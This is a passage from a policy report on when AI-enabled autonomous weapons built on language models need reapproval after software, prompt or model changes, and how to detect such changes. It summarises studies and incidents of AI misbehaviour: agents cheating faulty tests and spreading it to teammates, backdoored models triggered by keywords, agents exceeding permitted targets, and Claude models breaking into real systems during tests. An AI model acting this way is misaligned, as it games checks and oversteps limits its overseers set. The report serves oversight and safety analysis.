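| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard scaffold, switching from no reasoning to a little reasoning halved the score, although most engineers would expect it to help. Part of that drop could be chance. With the adapted scaffold, the same switch raised the score by 1.3 points. So a reviewer who had tested the reasoning setting under one scaffold would have learned little about its effect under the other.

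OpenAI's staff did not see the importance of memory in advance. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees describe being puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They read through its attempts and found that the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later measured a large gap itself.

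The effect on coding tasks is smaller. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on fixing faults in real software. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on this test by at most 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and at most 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

Reviewers can also find it hard to tell which part of a scaffold produced the effect. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that played ARC-AGI-3 on one graphics card with no internet connection, as a weapon without a data link might have to run. Frieder attributes its high score to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. In one entry, the software replaced the model with a retrained version six hours into a nine-hour run, so an approval that named one model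 version would have described only part of that run.

A reviewer who approves a tool for running code is in effect approving whatever programs the agent can write with it. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the agent first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that the agent tried to break out of its restricted workspace.

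These scores all measure capability, not whether an agent with a better memory is more likely to exceed its orders. A strike-planning assistant with a better memory might find launchers faster, or it might keep relying on an early mistake for longer.

### One sentence in a prompt

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides better evidence on obedience. Vaid gave AI agents coding tasks and checked their work with several tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could either report the fault or hand in correct code and accept that the faulty test would reject it. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

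When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When Vaid put agents in teams, 33 percent (133 of 408) cheated in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. A further experiment showed that the increase came from the wording of the teams' instructions rather than from teamwork. One sentence told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence and an empty record of past work, 44 percent (30 of 68) cheated.

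The sentence contains no instruction to cheat, and a reviewer could easily take it for a harmless note about procedure. With only 68 agents, the true rate could be from about 32 to 56 percent, but even the low end is more than four times the original rate. The team version had also changed two things at once, so Vaid needed a separate experiment to find the cause.

Something similar could happen with the strike-planning assistant. Suppose a developer adds the true statement "Nominations supported by two images go to the operator" to the prompt. The assistant might start counting blurry or unrelated pictures as the second image, or it might behave exactly as before. The coding result is a good reason to test such an edit, but it doesn't show how often similar edits would cause trouble in targeting.

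Other changes in wording have smaller effects. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74 and 80 percent on a set of difficult science questions, depending on the phrasing of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. A six-point spread is modest for a test, but a rise in a weapon's wrong nominations from 20 to 26 in every 100 would be serious.

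### New model versions

A model update can change how well an agent stays within its limits, even when the prompt and tools stay the same. OpenAI tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The Sol figure comes from a version without OpenAI's product safeguards, so customers probably saw the behavior less often.

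That update was an improvement, but the next ones are harder to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in ARC Prize's *Results* on November 17, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that "mission creep", or doing more than users had asked for, was common with the new version. But the same review quotes a test of professional work in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored four times as high on alignment as the previous best model, partly because it asked for permission before acting.

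Mowshowitz's conclusion rests largely on users' impressions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test. But both accounts could be right, because a model may ask for permission when it handles medical or insurance records and still go beyond its task elsewhere. A reviewer who relied on the professional test might approve the update as safer than the old model, while one who relied on users' impressions might reject it.

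Retraining a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The retrained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a short list of chosen questions, it did this about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained similar code but the user had asked for the flaws for a security class.

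So the apparent purpose of the training examples mattered as well as their content, which is hard for a reviewer to spot. The researchers also trained a version that behaved badly almost only when the question contained a trigger. Ordinary tests without the trigger would have missed this behavior.

The experiment undermines the common shortcut of testing only the skill that retraining was meant to improve. It used deliberately bad examples and an older model, so it does not show that retraining an image model on pictures of snowy launchers would make it malicious.

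### Several agents at once

Vaid's study involved six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and its later experiments looked at how agents affect one another. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this, and agents kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

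The agents learned of each other's work through a file. In the early team experiment, this file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labeled it accepted or rejected. A developer might add such a file to keep agents from repeating work, and would probably call the change a convenience.

This means that testing each of a weapon's agents separately isn't enough. Suppose one agent searches imagery for launchers and another checks the first one's nominations. If both can read a log of past approvals, the checker may start approving weak nominations that resemble ones approved before. Vaid tested agents on coding problems designed to encourage cheating, and a targeting system may encourage it less. However, getting a nomination past a check is similar enough to getting code past a test that developers should look for the same problem.

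### When the prompt is wrong about the world

Two sets of incidents from 2026 show agents acting on instructions that did not fit the situation.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

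A network connection that the testers did not know about turned a safe exercise into a real break-in, without any change to the model. Militaries also use the same software in exercises and operations. If someone forgot to remove "this is an exercise" from the strike-planning assistant's prompt before connecting it to live munitions, each change could look harmless to the person who made it.

In October, OpenAI described cases in which its agents read routine instructions too broadly and did things nobody had meant to authorize, ABC News reported. The company had no satisfying explanation. If a developer with full access to the model and its records can't explain such a case afterwards, a reviewer with a two-page description of a prompt edit is unlikely to predict it.

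Incidents are poor evidence of how often edits and instructions cause trouble, though, because companies publish the cases that went wrong and nobody counts the thousands that caused none.

### Tests in military settings

There is little public research on how configuration changes affect military agents. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five language models respond in their own words to a wargame about an international crisis. They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness and reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. For most of the models, rewording could alter the recommendations more than ordinary randomness did.

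This is a useful warning for anyone who treats rewording a prompt as merely an editorial change. But the models tested are now well out of date. The researchers also measured how much the answers differed in meaning, not whether any answer was wrong, and two different recommendations can both be sensible.

A more relevant study would have trained operators work with an agent on a targeting task while its tools and approval steps are varied. It would need operators because a change can affect them even if it doesn't change the model's output, as more detailed information did in the Israeli targeting experiments.

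### Counting the configurations

Even a modest system has more configurations than anyone can test fully. Suppose the strike-planning assistant has ten optional tools, five standard prompts and three approval modes. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of tools, and the total is

2¹⁰ × 5 × 3 = 15,360 configurations.

If each one required the 299 error-free trials needed to show an error rate below 1 percent, testers would have to run about 4.6 million trials. A computer could run the assistant's part by reusing the same 299 scenes, but the operator's part, at 15 seconds a target, would take about 19,000 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person.

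The total number of configurations usually overstates the problem, because most edits start from a configuration that testers already know. From any approved configuration, a developer can turn one of ten tools on or off, switch to one of four other prompts, or switch to one of two other approval modes. A test team could manage these 16 single changes. There are 113 ways to change two settings at once, and the number keeps growing with each further change. So testers can keep up if they check each change before someone makes the next one.

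Reviewers can also look for bad combinations without testing every configuration. About 15 well-chosen configurations are enough to include every possible pair of settings. Testing these would expose a tool that is dangerous only in one approval mode, if the test scenes bring out the danger. It could miss a fault that appears only when a particular tool, prompt and approval mode are used together.

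The count holds only if people choose from five fixed prompts. If a unit can type any prompt, the number of configurations has no practical limit. Memory adds more, because the assistant's saved notes differ from one unit to the next.

### Where prediction works

Many software changes have almost no effect, and developers can sometimes identify them in advance. Epoch AI made two updates to its coding test a day apart. On February 12, 2026, it made a major upgrade to the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use, and scores improved significantly. The next day it updated a piece of supporting software and noted that it did not expect scores to change (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*). It gave the first update a new main version number and the second a minor one. Software teams routinely sort changes this way, and a rule that treated both updates alike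 would waste reviewers' attention.

Reviewers can sometimes calculate the largest effect a change could have. Epoch left 16 tasks out of its test and could calculate that this would change a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, even if the model failed all 16 and solved everything else. A weapon developer could do the same for some changes. If an update affects only images taken at night, and a tenth of nominations come from night images, at most a tenth of nominations can change.

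The ARC-AGI-3 scores are also somewhat reassuring. With the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at all six reasoning settings. A system with enough memory may be less sensitive to its other settings. However, scores this close to 100 percent can't differ much, and a harder test might have revealed larger gaps.

Reviewers can also predict what a change makes possible much more reliably than what the model will then do. They can see from the permissions, without a trial, that giving Version C the tasking tool and a countdown lets the assistant start a strike without the operator. Removing the tool takes that ability away regardless of the prompt. But they can't tell from the permissions whether a new sentence in the prompt will make the assistant nominate more buses.

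A hard limit at the weapon interface makes use of this difference. It applies whatever the model requests, so reviewers have less to predict. But someone has to confirm that the limit works. The people who ran Anthropic's cybersecurity tests mistakenly believed that a boundary separated their models from the outside world.

### An experiment on the reviewers

Nearly all the research so far measures how much software changes alter an agent's behavior. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how well people predict those effects.

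Researchers could start with one frozen version of a strike-planning assistant in a simulator and several hundred real edits from the change logs of similar software. Before any trial, engineers, testers and military lawyers would read each edit and record whether they expected it to matter. "Matter" would need a fixed meaning, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the rate of wrong target nominations, any strike order without the required approval, or a clear drop in the number of errors operators catch. The researchers would then run every edited version on the same scenes, with trained operators, and compare the results with the predictions.

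The most important result would be the share of harmful changes that reviewers had called harmless. To show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers miss fewer than one harmful change in 20, the researchers would need them to catch all of 59 harmful changes. If one edit in ten is harmful, the test would require about 590 edits. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because reviewers could catch every harmful change by flagging every edit, but that would save no time.

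A second round should apply the edits two or three at a time, including some that reviewers had correctly judged harmless individually. An opposing team should also be allowed to attack each version, since an edit that makes no difference in peacetime may create a weakness that an enemy could exploit. The test range that President Trump ordered in June would be a natural place to do this.

If reviewers caught nearly all the harmful edits and flagged few others, officials could safely approve a range of changes in advance, and words like "substantially" would be workable. If reviewers judged single edits well but combinations badly, officials could require a new test of the whole system after a set number of edits. If they often missed harmful single edits, every change would need a test, however small it looked. If the tests failed to find faults that the opposing team found later, people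 who would refuse approval would have their strongest evidence yet.

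## Has the senior review worked, and could it run more often?

Even if reviewers could predict which edits matter, officials would still have to hold the reviews. Nobody outside the government knows how many they have held since the directive first appeared in 2012. No official appears to have publicly named a weapon that went through one.

### The public record

As of 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that the Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had gone through it.

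Since the 2023 reissue, officials have mostly declined to answer questions about the senior review. Five days after the new text took effect, one official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that other officials said the same all year. A spokesperson would not say whether any autonomous weapon had been through the review, and gave no reason.

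In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," but said the details were classified. At least one weapon may have been under review by then, or the expert may have meant only that the new working group had started work.

In June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the process. No approval, rejection or waiver since then appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service noted in March that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

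Congress should know more, because the law requires yearly reports on approvals and notice of any waiver. Each waiver notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary may put details in a classified annex. None of these reports or notices seems to be public. Congress may also never have learned of any waiver granted before the notice rule existed.

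Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons officials approved, how many they rejected or how long the reviews took. They also can't tell whether any service has ever sent a modified weapon back for a new review, so the modification clause may have gone unused since it appeared in 2023.

Some of this secrecy has a clear military purpose. An enemy who learned that a certain drone could keep attacking after losing contact with its operator would know that jamming the link would not be enough to stop it. A yearly total would seem less useful to an enemy.

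### The watchdog's study of ten AI projects

The closest thing to an outside inspection of the senior review is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examines how the Pentagon applies its guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The study covers some of the same safeguards as the senior review, though it did not set out to examine that review.

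GAO surveyed the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies about one AI project each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department by February 2026 but thought the real number was probably higher.

The guidance comes from a 2021 memo that lists six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the memo was "not a department instruction" but that the department had signaled people should follow it (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

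Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, but four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the AI's output after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in using the AI in operations.

Two written answers matter particularly for software that changes after approval. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. If a vendor won't explain what is in a model, a reviewer will struggle to find out what changed in the next version.

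The survey is weak evidence about the department as a whole. GAO cautioned that the results do not generalize, and the answers date from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent. Some projects were also at an early stage, when "don't know" may be an honest answer about monitoring. But the three senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists before an autonomous weapon is fielded, so a program should fail the second approval if its officials still don't know.

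GAO's findings about staffing are firmer because they come from the department's own records and officials. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department, including the Joint Staff, said that during that period they had problems the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were unfinished.

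The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer, which has a seat on the working group that advises the senior officials. Since August 2025 that office has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who signs the first approval and runs the board that removes barriers to AI. The office's adviser may therefore have to go against a superior's priorities to object to a weapon.

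GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by October 22, according to NPR. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

### Fewer people to check the tests

Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. The director decides how much testing a changed weapon needs.

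In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth blamed redundant and non-essential work for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

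The office had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, or 1.8 for each of the 94 employees before the cut and 3.8 for each of the 45 who remained. Both headcounts probably include administrative staff, which would make the number of programs per specialist higher.

The specialists told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. A halted support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). But GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe, since the services run the tests themselves.

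Another way to match work to a smaller staff is to oversee fewer programs. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained that the testing office had dropped one of the Army's highest-priority aircraft from its list. Her letter also cites a June 2025 headline that put the budget cut at 80 percent. Liang reported that the fiscal year 2027 request would cut the budget by two-thirds, but it is unclear whether that would be a further cut to an already reduced budget.

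No public source appears to give a measurement of how long a senior review takes. Descriptions of the process differ widely. Horowitz called it a simple checklist, while CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described it as "incredibly rigorous".

### A rough estimate of the workload

The number of reviews a month is the number of programs, times the monthly changes per program, times the share of changes that need review. Nobody has published these figures for weapons built on general-purpose models, so the inputs below are assumptions.

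If 20 such programs each made five changes a month, such as four prompt edits and one new model or tool, there would be 100 changes a month.

Suppose each review takes one tester one month, and the testing office assigns staff in proportion to the number of programs. Twenty programs would be about 12 percent of the office's list, and 12 percent of its 45 people is about five, so it could support about five reviews a month.

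| Share of changes that need review | Reviews a month | Share of testers' capacity | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 200% | 60 reviews |
| 5% | 5 | 100% | None, if requests arrive evenly |
| 1% | 1 | 20% | None |

At 10 percent, a program that submitted a change after the first year would wait another 12 months just for the backlog to clear. That is too long for an update that stays useful for a few months at most, as many do in Ukraine. At 1 percent, a tester could usually start on a change at once.

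Before the staff cuts, the office had 94 people. By the same calculation, it could have spared about 11 of them, enough to handle ten reviews a month without a backlog.

The senior officials could be a bottleneck too. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both approvals that a substantially changed weapon needs, so at 10 percent each would have 20 decisions a month, or about one every working day. They could hardly study each file, so they might end up just signing off on other people's work. At 1 percent, each would have two decisions a month.

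Programs could also save up their changes and submit them together once a quarter, though an urgent fix might then wait three months. If 10 percent of changes need review, the chance that at least one of a program's 15 quarterly changes needs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. Twenty programs would then need about 16 reviews a quarter, or a little over five a month. That is close to what five testers can do, as long as reviewing a combined submission takes no longer than reviewing a single change.

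The estimate depends heavily on the number of programs. If general-purpose models spread to all 173 programs on the oversight list and the same five testers did the work, even a 1 percent share would produce about nine reviews a month. The load is probably far smaller under the current directive, because its modification clause applies only to autonomous weapons that have already passed a senior review.

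Sending a low share of changes to review is useful only if the rule catches the dangerous ones. If ten changes a month are dangerous and the rule sends one of them to reviewers, the queue will be short because nine dangerous changes went unreviewed. Someone also has to sort all 100 changes. At an hour each, that would take one person about two and a half weeks a month, which is little time compared with ten full reviews.

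### Why there may have been few reviews

The rule might be deterring developers. A program manager who expects a hard review by three senior officials has a reason to leave out autonomy that the weapon does not need, or to drop a design that could not pass. Horowitz doubts that an autonomous weapon built on a language model would survive the process. If developers agree with him, the rule may have prevented such weapons without anyone holding a review.

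Programs might instead stay outside the rule through exemptions or by not being labeled autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense pointed out that waivers could also explain the 2019 statement. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a project to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. She may have been right, but outsiders could not check which drones waited for an operator's command.

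The testing office has a similar worry about its own rules. Its staff told GAO that the services could avoid some operational tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. GAO did not report that any program had done this.

Another explanation is that there was little to review. The Congressional Research Service writes that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development. Some that have been in service for decades, such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles, appear to fit the exemption for supervised defense. This could explain most of the record up to 2019, but it is less convincing for the years since, when much more money and effort have gone into drones.

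A written exemption may not show whether the review rule deterred a developer from building an autonomous weapon or the developer just avoided review. Suppose a developer adds an approval step to a drone so that it counts as semi-autonomous. If an operator really decides on each target, the rule has achieved its purpose. But if a unit can switch the step off in a settings menu, the program has escaped review with a weapon that could quickly become autonomous.

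To tell them apart, investigators would need records that the Pentagon already has or could collect:

| Evidence | If the rule deters risky designs | If programs avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the working group, and what happened next | Programs remove autonomous functions | Programs change the label and keep the design |
| Written exemptions | Weapons clearly fit | Many rely on broad readings of words such as "defending" |
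| Inspection of exempt weapons | The software cannot attack without an operator | An autonomous mode is installed but switched off |
| Change logs after fielding | Approval steps stay in place | People loosen them without asking for a review |

The inspections would be the most informative, because program offices write the paperwork themselves. Few inspections would be needed at first. If one exempt weapon in ten had a hidden autonomous mode, inspectors who examined 20 at random would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

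The Pentagon could also publish yearly totals of questions, exemptions, reviews, rejections and waivers without naming any weapon. Small totals might still reveal information about a particular weapon. If approvals rose from zero to one in the year a company delivered a much-publicized drone, an enemy could guess that the drone had passed.

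## Which changes could trigger reapproval, and how they could be detected

Under the rough assumptions behind the workload estimate, 20 weapon programs would make 100 software changes a month, and testers could fully review about five of them. A workable rule would have to clear most changes quickly but still stop the few that need officials' attention.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, comes close to requiring such a rule. Program managers must decide in advance which criteria will trigger new operational tests after fielding. But the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test methods for it mature. The developers of the strike-planning assistant would therefore not have to define their triggers in advance, although Directive 3000.09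 still requires tests after changes to a weapon.

The scheme below is an illustration, except for the parts attributed to a named rule or proposal.

### What the baseline would record

Officials can't tell whether a weapon has changed unless they know exactly what they approved. For the strike-planning assistant, the baseline would need to list at least eight items.

| Item | What to record | A change that a vaguer record would hide |
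|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model file and its settings | The vendor ships an update under the same name |
| System prompt | The full text | Someone adds fuel trucks to the target types |
| Tools | Each tool and every action it offers | A map tool gains a "send" function |
| Permissions | What each tool and user can read or alter | Read access to the target list becomes write access |
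| Agent code | The control loop, step limits and memory rules | The agent starts by itself when new imagery arrives |
| Data sources | Each feed and who can add to it | Intercepted enemy messages join the feed |
| Approval steps | Who decides, on how many targets, in how much time, and what silence means | The countdown drops from 30 seconds to 5 |
| Connected weapons | The types, the number and the area where they may strike | A munition with a larger warhead replaces the old one |

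The assistant's saved notes and incoming imagery change constantly. If the baseline included their contents, every new note would create a new configuration, so the baseline can specify only the rules for them, such as what the assistant may save and for how long.

The Department of War's September software instruction requires an inventory of software components. The inventory rule does not name prompts, permissions or approval steps, so a program office would have to add them.

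### How the military already controls changes

Military engineers have long used configuration management to prevent unrecorded changes to aircraft and weapons. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process for Configuration Change Management* (2024) describes three baselines that each Air Force program keeps: a functional baseline (what the system must do), an allocated baseline (which part does what) and a product baseline (how it is built).

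Anyone who wants to change a baseline sends the program office a request. If the office agrees, someone writes a formal proposal, and specialists assess how the change would affect cybersecurity and airworthiness. A control board with members from engineering, testing, training and other offices then advises its chair, who is usually the program manager. The chair approves, rejects or defers the change.

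The process includes 30 days for writing the proposal, 20 for the program team's review and 20 for the board's. If every step took its full time and none overlapped, approval would take 94 days. That may suit a hardware change such as a new antenna, but it is slow for a prompt edit, which a unit can make in a minute.

The military divides engineering changes into major and minor ones. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015), which takes its definition from the Pentagon's standard change form, counts a change as major if it affects any item on a list that includes safety requirements, approved baselines, connected equipment, performance, operator training, users' skills and human factors. Minor changes are limited to administrative or documentation corrections.

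Cutting the assistant's countdown from 30 seconds to 5 would be a major change because it affects human factors and probably training. The engineering rules therefore cover the operator's role, but the directive's modification clause omits it.

They are much less useful for sorting prompt edits. A change that "corrects deficiencies" is major, so nearly every useful edit would go to the board. A prompt also looks like documentation, so a developer might record a new sentence as a wording correction even though it changes what the assistant does. As a safeguard against this, the Air Force process requires government staff to agree on how to classify each change.

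Even a major change goes only to the program's own board. A program office could link the board to the senior review by adding a question to the change form about whether the change gives the software a new route to a weapon or takes a decision away from a person. If the answer were yes, the three senior officials would have to approve the change.

The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance*, a handbook for program managers, cannot be cited as a requirement. Contracts can instead make configuration management mandatory by using EIA-649-1, an industry standard with binding wording.

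### Four kinds of trigger

A reapproval rule could respond to changes in the software's parts, its authority, its behavior or its use.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed item changes | Any difference from the baseline | New enemy tricks, new uses and operators' growing trust in the same software | Very many, including spelling fixes |
| Authority grows | A new route to a weapon, or the removal of an approval step | Worse targets, hurried operators and lost functions | Few, such as a route that works only in training |
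| Tested behavior shifts | Results move past a limit that officials set in advance | Faults that the test scenes do not bring out | Some, by chance |
| Use leaves the approved mission | New targets, places or purposes | Changes in how the software carries out the same mission | Some, such as a brief stray across a boundary |

A computer can detect a changed item almost at once. But if every change needed senior review, the testers would face about 20 times as many reviews as they could handle. It is better for a change to start an automatic test.

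Engineers would check for new authority by tracing every route from the model to a weapon and marking where a person must act. They also have to work backward from the weapon. Version B's tool can only add entries to a target list, but if another program later let its munitions read targets straight from that list, the assistant's nominations would become strike orders without any change to the assistant.

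A system's behavior is hard to test on the model alone. In its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends evaluating AI that is part of a platform in its full system and mission context, along with the people who use it. A test that counted only correct nominations would give Versions B and C the same score, even if operators caught fewer mistakes with C's batch screen.

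A unit can use an assistant outside its approved mission without changing any part of the system. For example, an officer might ask an assistant approved for finding launchers to rank government buildings. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit, warns that a change in an AI system's context of use can require a new review under the directive. Software can check whether a strike falls inside the approved area, but someone would have to read a sample of requests to learn what people use the assistant for.

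The next table compares each version of the assistant with the one before it.

| New version | Listed item changes? | Authority grows? | Tested behavior shifts? | Use leaves the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers questions about imagery | Sets the baseline | Has no route to a weapon | Sets the reference results | Sets the approved use |
| B: nominates targets | Yes: prompt and tool | No: the tool only adds to a list | Yes: nominations begin | Yes: it now helps choose targets |
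| C: accepts batches for approval | Yes: approval step | No: an operator still approves | Only if operators take part in the test | No |
| D: sends coordinates after 30 seconds of silence | Yes: tool, approval step and connected weapons | Yes: a new route, and no required approval | Yes, if the test follows the order to the munition | No: same launchers, same area |
| E: stops sending coordinates after a model update | Yes: model version | No | Yes, if the test checks that coordinates arrive | No |

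The authority trigger flags Version D, which most clearly needs senior review, and raises no false alarms. It misses Version C, which leaves the operator 15 seconds for each target. Officials could close that gap by including a minimum time per target in the approval. With a 60-second minimum, the batch screen would break the limit and suspend the approval, even if nobody regarded the screen as a new kind of authority.

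A sensible division of work would have the senior officials review any change that gives the assistant new authority, and have automated tests check every other listed change. If a test showed worse behavior, the program office would switch off the affected function. If a unit used the assistant outside its mission, its commander would have to stop that use until officials approved it.

### When the software does less

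Version E needs a different response from Version D. If officials suspended the whole approval, a crew that had just lost its tasking tool would also lose its target list.

A better plan is to approve a fallback in advance. If the tasking tool failed, the software would return to Version C's approval screen, and the crew would send coordinates by hand as they had practiced. The munition should also confirm receipt of its coordinates, and the screen should warn the crew if no confirmation arrives within a few seconds.

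Testers can detect large losses of function with few tests. If an update makes the assistant refuse 1 tasking request in 20, replaying 59 independent requests has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one refusal. If the assistant refuses every request, replaying one is enough.

If everything else is the same, the crew could go back to the previous model without a new test, because officials approved that configuration. Rewriting the prompt to make the new model follow instructions would require a new test.

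An update can also remove a behavior that kept people safe, such as warning that a launcher is parked beside a school. The assistant would then nominate more targets and might look more capable. To detect this, testers need scenarios in which the right response is to warn, ask or refuse.

### Controls on the software and the weapon

A digital signature can tie an approval to one exact configuration. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the model file, prompt, permissions and other baseline items. Changing one character in any of these items produces a different hash. The approving office signs the hash with a secret key, and other computers can check the signature but can't forge it.

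The Department of War already requires a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody" for its software and components. Extending this requirement to prompts and approval settings would be technically simple.

The munition's control software could then reject commands from any configuration without a valid signature. A protected chip can measure the assistant's software and sign the result. The assistant can't reliably report its own hash, because an altered version could send the approved one. The control software should request a new measurement before each strike order, since someone could edit the prompt after the assistant starts.

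For Version C, the weapon could also require a signature from the operator's terminal, made with a key that the assistant can't use. If a developer left the tasking tool installed and the assistant used it, the coordinates would arrive without the operator's signature and the weapon would reject them.

These checks would offer little protection if the person who edited a prompt could also approve the edit. A unit might write its own edits and independent testers might sign routine ones, but only the senior officials' staff would hold the key needed to sign a change that opens a new route to a weapon. The assistant should hold no signing keys. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center already lists access controls, set times for making changes, and audits among its protections against unauthorized changes.

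Logs help investigators find out afterward what happened. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so deleting or rewriting an old entry breaks the chain. The unit would have to send copies elsewhere regularly, since someone who controlled the only copy could rebuild the whole chain. The log can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

The Department of Defense already partly requires the ability to return to an earlier version. Its 2024 test manual tells testers to support ways to "revert to prior versions or safer modes" if a fielded system performs badly. For an agent, this means restoring the old prompt, tools and permissions along with the model. It may also mean deleting notes that the faulty version saved, so that the old version doesn't read them and repeat the mistakes. If engineers discover a security flaw in the old version, the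 approving office needs a way to cancel that version's signature.

Approvals could expire after a set time or number of changes. The Coons-Reed bill would set the limit at three years, which is a long time for software that changes every month. An approval might instead last 90 days or ten changes, whichever came first, before testers had to check the complete configuration again. Expiry should not switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. When Version D's approval lapsed, the weapon could start requiring an operator's signature for every strike, as in Version C, after several days of warnings.

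### Autonomy certificates

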